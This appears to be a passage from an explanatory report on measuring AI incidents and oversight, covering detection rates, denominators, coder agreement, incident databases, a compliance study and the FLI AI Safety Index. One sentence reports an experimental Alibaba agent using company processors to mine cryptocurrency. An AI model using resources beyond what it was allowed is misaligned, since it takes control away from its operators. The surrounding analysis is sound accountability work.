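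Dividing the logged incidents by the detection rate corrects for this, but someone has to measure the detection rate. Suppose an outside tester plants 50 faults in each firm, and the first firm notices 40 and the second five. The 95% confidence intervals for their detection rates are about 67% to 89% and 4% to 21%. The first firm therefore had roughly 54 to 72 incidents and the second 94 to 460, ignoring chance variation in which real incidents they noticed. The second estimate is very rough, but the ranges don't overlap, so even this small test reverses the ranking. The method requires planted faults that are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

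### Incidents per what?

An office with 60 serious incidents in 600,000 decisions has a rate of 10 per 100,000, half that of an office with 20 in 100,000. Judged by incident counts alone, the first office would look three times worse.

The choice of denominator can also change the ranking. In the table below, two chatbots have 30 incidents each.

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 500,000 |
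| Hours of use | 2 million | 10 million |
| Incidents per million users | 30 | 60 |
| Incidents per million hours | 15 | 3 |

X is safer per user and Y is safer per hour. The rate per user is closer to the chance that a given person comes to harm, while the rate per hour adjusts for how much people use the chatbot. For a system that decides claims, the natural denominator is the number of decisions. For an agent, it may be the number of actions that could do damage, because an hour of reading files carries less risk than an hour of sending payments.

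Rates can still mislead if the offices handle different kinds of cases. As in the earlier drift example, the same AI can have an error rate of 1% in an office where 10% of claimants are self-employed and 1.5% in one where 20% are. The ministry should compare the offices on the same kinds of claim, or it will blame the second office for a difference caused by its mix of claimants.

### Repeated failures and deployment dates

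The benefits office recorded its 30 wrong refusals as one incident, but another office might have recorded 30. Similarly, Claude's 20 incomplete visa applications could count as one incident, two (one for each month in which it happened) or 20. Sidhu and colleagues raise a harder case, in which one model causes harm in many separate deployments. The simplest solution is to publish separate counts of causes, events and people affected, so that readers can compare organisations on the same measure.

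Lifecycle features also require a deployment date, which is hard to give for a system that keeps changing. Suppose the benefits office's AI handled its first live claim in January of last year, and model 4.2 handled its first on 1 October this year. The wrong refusal of claim 48213 on 7 October came 21 months after deployment if counted from the first date, or six days after if counted from the second. A researcher studying whether failures happen soon after deployment would reach opposite conclusions from the two dates.

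"Tested before deployment" has the same weakness. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI developers, reports OpenAI's disclosure that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI fits the description if deployment means public release, but not if it includes use by its own staff.

The European Commission's template for incident reports asks for a start date, an end date and a date of detection, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that it doesn't formally define them. The end date could be the day the organisation fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. For claim 48213, these could be the day the office raised the page limit and the later day it paid the claimant.

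A dated list of versions would be more useful than a single deployment date. If the office also recorded how many claims each version handled, it could calculate each version's error rate. Model 4.2 wrongly refused 30 of the 1,000 long claims it handled in October, and that 3% error rate would stand out even if the AI's overall rate had barely changed.

### Incident databases as data

Researchers who can't see organisations' own logs often use public databases. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,705 entries from the three best-known: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor.

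| Database | How it collects entries | What it includes | Entries analysed | No response found in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Editors collect reports, and anyone can submit one | Alleged harm or near harm | 1,200 | 64 (5%) |
| AIAAIC Repository | Staff and public submissions | Public events that caused or could cause harm | 1,478 | 260 (18%) |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Near-continuous tracking of news media | Harm, and hazards that could lead to it | 7,027 | 2,479 (35%) |

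The OECD's monitor supplied almost six times as many entries as the AI Incident Database, but the difference reflects how the two collect and define incidents, not how much harm occurred. Some of the 9,705 entries describe the same incident, because Popchanovska and colleagues did not remove events that appear in more than one database. Even within one database, the count can rise because volunteers are more active. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database encourages submissions with a leaderboard.

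In the last column, missing information can look like evidence that a company did nothing. A language model read one article per entry and returned "No mitigation taken" if the article described no response, or no AI incident at all. A second model compared a random sample of 100 entries with the full articles and judged all 26 such labels correct, but "correct" means only that the article mentions no response. The company may have retrained its model without telling a journalist. It may also have acted after the article came out, and the study usually relied on the first article linked to an incident. Popchanovska and colleagues say that their data cover what the public can see, and that news reports are more likely to cover lawsuits and fines than engineering fixes.

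The AIAAIC Repository's definition goes further and requires that an event become public, so a fault that a firm finds and quietly repairs can't appear there, however serious it was. The databases are still a good source of failures to plant in a test or add to an office's list of risks. But they contain no denominators and an unknown share of all incidents, so ranking companies by number of entries would largely measure fame and press attention.

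### How often coders agree

Someone also has to read each report and decide which features it shows. Popchanovska and colleagues had two people independently label 300 records, giving each record up to five of 32 response types. The two labellers chose identical sets of labels for only 81 records (27%).

One of the labels was "Post-Deployment Monitoring". The first coder used it for 29 records and the second for 40, and they agreed on 27 of these. They also agreed that it did not apply to 258 others, so they agreed on 95% of all records. That sounds better than it is, because two people who rarely use a label will agree on most records by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

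κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For monitoring, κ is (0.95 − 0.796) ÷ (1 − 0.796), or about 0.755. Researchers conventionally call this "substantial", but the second coder would still report 38% more cases of monitoring than the first. For "Conflict of Interest Protections", the coders agreed on 97% of records but κ was only 0.17, because they agreed on one of the ten records that either had marked.

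The language model's labels agreed with each of the two human coders' labels more closely than the coders' labels agreed with each other. This doesn't show that the model's labels were correct. The model and the coders all worked from the same extracted list of actions instead of the full articles, so they would share any mistake in that list. When Popchanovska and colleagues checked the extraction, they found that 87% of the statements were faithful to the source.

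Other studies suggest that agreement between coders depends heavily on which feature they are coding. In *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022), two coders reached an average of 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, but only 0.43 for AI in recruitment. One coder had classed dismissals decided by AI as recruitment, and the other as supervision of staff. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and checked agreement on 150 of them. Coders agreed acceptably on the kind of harm but only moderately on how the AI had failed, so the paper presents its findings about failures as provisional.

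*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), which sorted 156 service failures by cause, reports better agreement between coders, with a kappa of 0.89 in a check of 31 incidents. This could be because the coders had only four causes to choose from, because they had revised their rulebook after a trial round, or because they were classifying production incidents instead of news stories. A ministry could easily copy the rulebook and the trial round. It should then publish the agreement for each feature, because a good average can hide a feature on which coders hardly agree.

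### 480 incidents and nine provisions

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used incident reports to assess AI governance in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, leaving out deliberate misuse, scams, copyright disputes and other cases they considered less relevant. An automated analysis then searched the reports and database fields for signs of compliance with nine provisions of the EU AI Act, the NIST framework and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It rated each incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

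Mumtaz and colleagues report that 77.1% of the incidents showed no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires. Of the 24 incidents that organisations detected through their own monitoring, 87.5% counted as fully or partially compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. The researchers conclude that internal monitoring is a strong indicator of compliance and plausibly contributes to it directly.

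Part of that gap is built into the method. The study's coding table lists the detection method and monitoring keywords as the evidence for compliance with Article 72. An organisation that found an incident through its monitoring therefore got credit for monitoring, and the study then compared compliance by how the incident was found. Suppose a case counted as compliant if monitoring found the incident or the report contained a keyword, and 5% of all reports contained one by chance. Internally detected cases would score 100% and the others 5%, even if the two groups of organisations were otherwise identical.

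The actual rule must have been more complicated, since three of the 24 internally detected cases did not count as compliant. Mumtaz and colleagues don't publish enough detail to show how much of the gap the rule created. Their significance test makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out a link produced by the coding. The gap under the NIST framework is much smaller, at 95.8% against 58.1%. The NIST coding did not use the detection method directly, although a report about an internally detected incident is more likely to mention monitoring.

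The sample is also very small, since the 87.5% represents 21 of 24 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. How the cases became public is a bigger problem, because most faults that a company finds and fixes never reach the news. The 24 cases may therefore come mainly from companies that chose to publish accounts of their own good work.

### Silence in a news report

The 77.1% figure measures what reports mention. Only 45 of the 480 incidents, or 9.4%, counted as showing monitoring. We would expect that result if 9.4% of organisations monitored their AI and reporters always mentioned it, or if every organisation did and reporters mentioned it about one time in 11.

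Mumtaz and colleagues say they treat insufficient evidence separately from non-compliance, but they don't do so consistently. They classify 77.1% of incidents as non-compliant because the reports showed no evidence of monitoring. In a later table, they describe continuous monitoring as "absent" in 90.6% of incidents, which is all but the 45 counted as compliant. That 90.6% includes about 65 incidents they had classified as neither compliant nor non-compliant.

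The same problem affects the study's finding that 99.6% of incidents lacked evidence of a data protection impact assessment. The GDPR requires these assessments of privacy risks for high-risk processing, under Article 35, but doesn't oblige organisations to publish them, so a news report would rarely mention one. The percentage also appears to cover all 480 incidents, although the study considers the GDPR applicable to only 219. Article 35 isn't among the nine provisions in the coding table, so it is unclear how the study looked for the assessments.

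Organisations mostly had no monitoring duty to comply with under the AI Act, because Article 72 did not formally apply until August 2026 and probably binds nobody before December 2027. Article 72 also covers only high-risk systems within the Act's scope, but the study's percentages for it include all 480 incidents, regardless of where they happened or what the system did. The percentages could at most show how many organisations would have had public evidence of monitoring if the rule had applied.

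The labels for the NIST framework don't match NIST's text either:

| NIST category | Label in the study | Subject in the NIST framework |
|---|---|---|
| MANAGE 1 | Monitoring | Ranking risks by priority and responding to them |
| MANAGE 2 | Risk response | Strategies to increase benefits and reduce harm, including ways to deactivate a system |
| MANAGE 3 | Communication | Risks and benefits from third parties, such as suppliers |
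| MANAGE 4 | Decommissioning | Plans for response, recovery and communication, including monitoring after deployment |
| GOVERN 4 | Accountability structures | A culture in which teams consider and communicate risk |

The study's label for MANAGE 2 is partly right, and decommissioning is one of several items under MANAGE 4. But NIST puts accountability structures under GOVERN 2 and monitoring after deployment under MANAGE 4. The study's best NIST result is under MANAGE 4, where 57.5% of incidents involved a recall, suspension or shutdown. It reports a rate of only 9.4% for monitoring, which it places under MANAGE 1. Both findings belong mainly under MANAGE 4 in NIST's scheme, so the study can't show which NIST categories organisations follow best.

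Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that the group of 24 is small, that organisations with internal monitoring may be better run in other ways, and that the database probably misses incidents that organisations resolve privately. They say that their coding is no substitute for a legal assessment and that future work should compare it with experts' judgements. They also describe their projection that compliance with the AI Act could rise from below 10% to above 85% as an association, not a causal estimate.

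The study is reasonable evidence that public reports seldom mention monitoring, and that outsiders reveal most of the incidents that reach this database. It can't show how many organisations monitor their AI, or whether monitoring reduces harm. Answering those questions would also require data on systems that did not fail.

### A current index of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers twice a year. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade the domains within their expertise. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get each company's overall score. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4.3, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Mistral came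 last with 0.33.

Small differences in these scores mean very little. OpenAI's grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* fell from a C+ in 2025 to a C in 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, just below the C+ threshold of 2.3. One passage of the 2026 report still lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators and a new reviewer, either of which could easily move a score by 0.03. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed.

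Some of the weights are also hidden, because each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters within a domain. The domains count equally, so the four indicators on existential safety together carry as much weight as the ten on information sharing.

Missing data may have a larger effect. Five companies answered the institute's survey, and the four that didn't (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the four lowest scores. Companies that neglect safety may be more likely to ignore surveys, but missing answers also give reviewers less to credit. Two of the indicators are answering the survey and endorsing a statement the institute promotes against building superintelligence. These measure a company's cooperation or agreement with the institute more than its controls. The evidence sheet also lists survey answers on emergency response under Alibaba Cloud, which did not return the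 survey, according to the index.

The institute accepts that it can't verify companies' claims and that, because companies control what they disclose, it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A failing grade for a company that publishes almost nothing is therefore good evidence that the company is secretive, but weaker evidence that it lacks controls.

One of the new indicators covers major safety incidents. Sensibly, reviewers are asked to judge each company's record and response, not to count cases. The evidence sheet lists five cases for OpenAI, mostly lawsuits and criminal investigations, and one for xAI. But in xAI's single case, researchers estimated that its Grok model produced about 3 million sexualised images in less than two weeks.

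The entries also come from very different sources. Alibaba's own firewall caught an experimental agent using the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, and its researchers described this in a paper. Outside researchers found an unprotected DeepSeek database with more than a million records. Other entries concern hackers' attacks on DeepSeek and Mistral, which reflect the companies' security rather than how their AI behaved. A simple count would weight all of these equally and penalise Alibaba for publishing.

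The index shows which companies publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers or allow outside testing. It contains much less evidence on how well those controls work. It also grades developers, so the ministry can't use it to find out whether reviewers in a particular benefits office catch the AI's errors.

### Better measures and what they require

The ministry could compare its offices on results instead, but each measure needs data that a public scorecard lacks.

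| Measure | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Catch rate and false alarm rate on the same seeded errors | An outside tester, new errors for each round and a sample of sound recommendations |
| Share of final decisions that are seriously wrong | Experts who decide a random sample afresh, and an adjustment for the kinds of claim |
| Incidents per 100,000 decisions, corrected for detection | One definition, one rule for repeated failures, usage figures and a detection test |
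| Share of serious failures that the office found before outsiders did | Access to complaints, appeals and regulators' files |
| Median and longest detection delay | Start dates worked out from the logs, and revisions when older failures come to light |
| Share of harmed people who received a remedy within 30 days | A search for everyone affected, not only those who complained |

The share of wrong final decisions comes closest to measuring harm, but it takes a lot of work to measure. Experts would have to check about 2,300 claims in each office to tell a rate of 1% from one of 2%. For 20 offices, that is 46,000 claims and about 7,700 hours of work.

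A smaller sample can still identify the worst offices. Suppose experts check 500 claims in each office and investigate any office with at least 12 serious errors. An office with an error rate of 4% would be investigated about 98% of the time. If all 20 offices had a rate of 1%, the chance of investigating at least one by mistake would be only about one in ten. The checks would take about 1,700 hours. The ministry should publish which offices are clearly worse than the rest, without ranking the others, because most differences between them would be due to chance.

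Some of these measures are easy to manipulate. An office could raise the share of failures it finds first by making it harder to complain, so the ministry should run its own complaints channel. An office could also shorten its reported detection delay by recording a failure as starting later than it did, so someone outside the office should check the dates against the logs. If an office refuses a test, the table entry should be "refused", not a blank or a zero.

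A ministry can order its own offices to take part in a comparison. Private companies have little reason to share usage figures, complaints and test results that might make them look worse than a competitor, so a regulator would have to require them to by law, or a large customer by contract.
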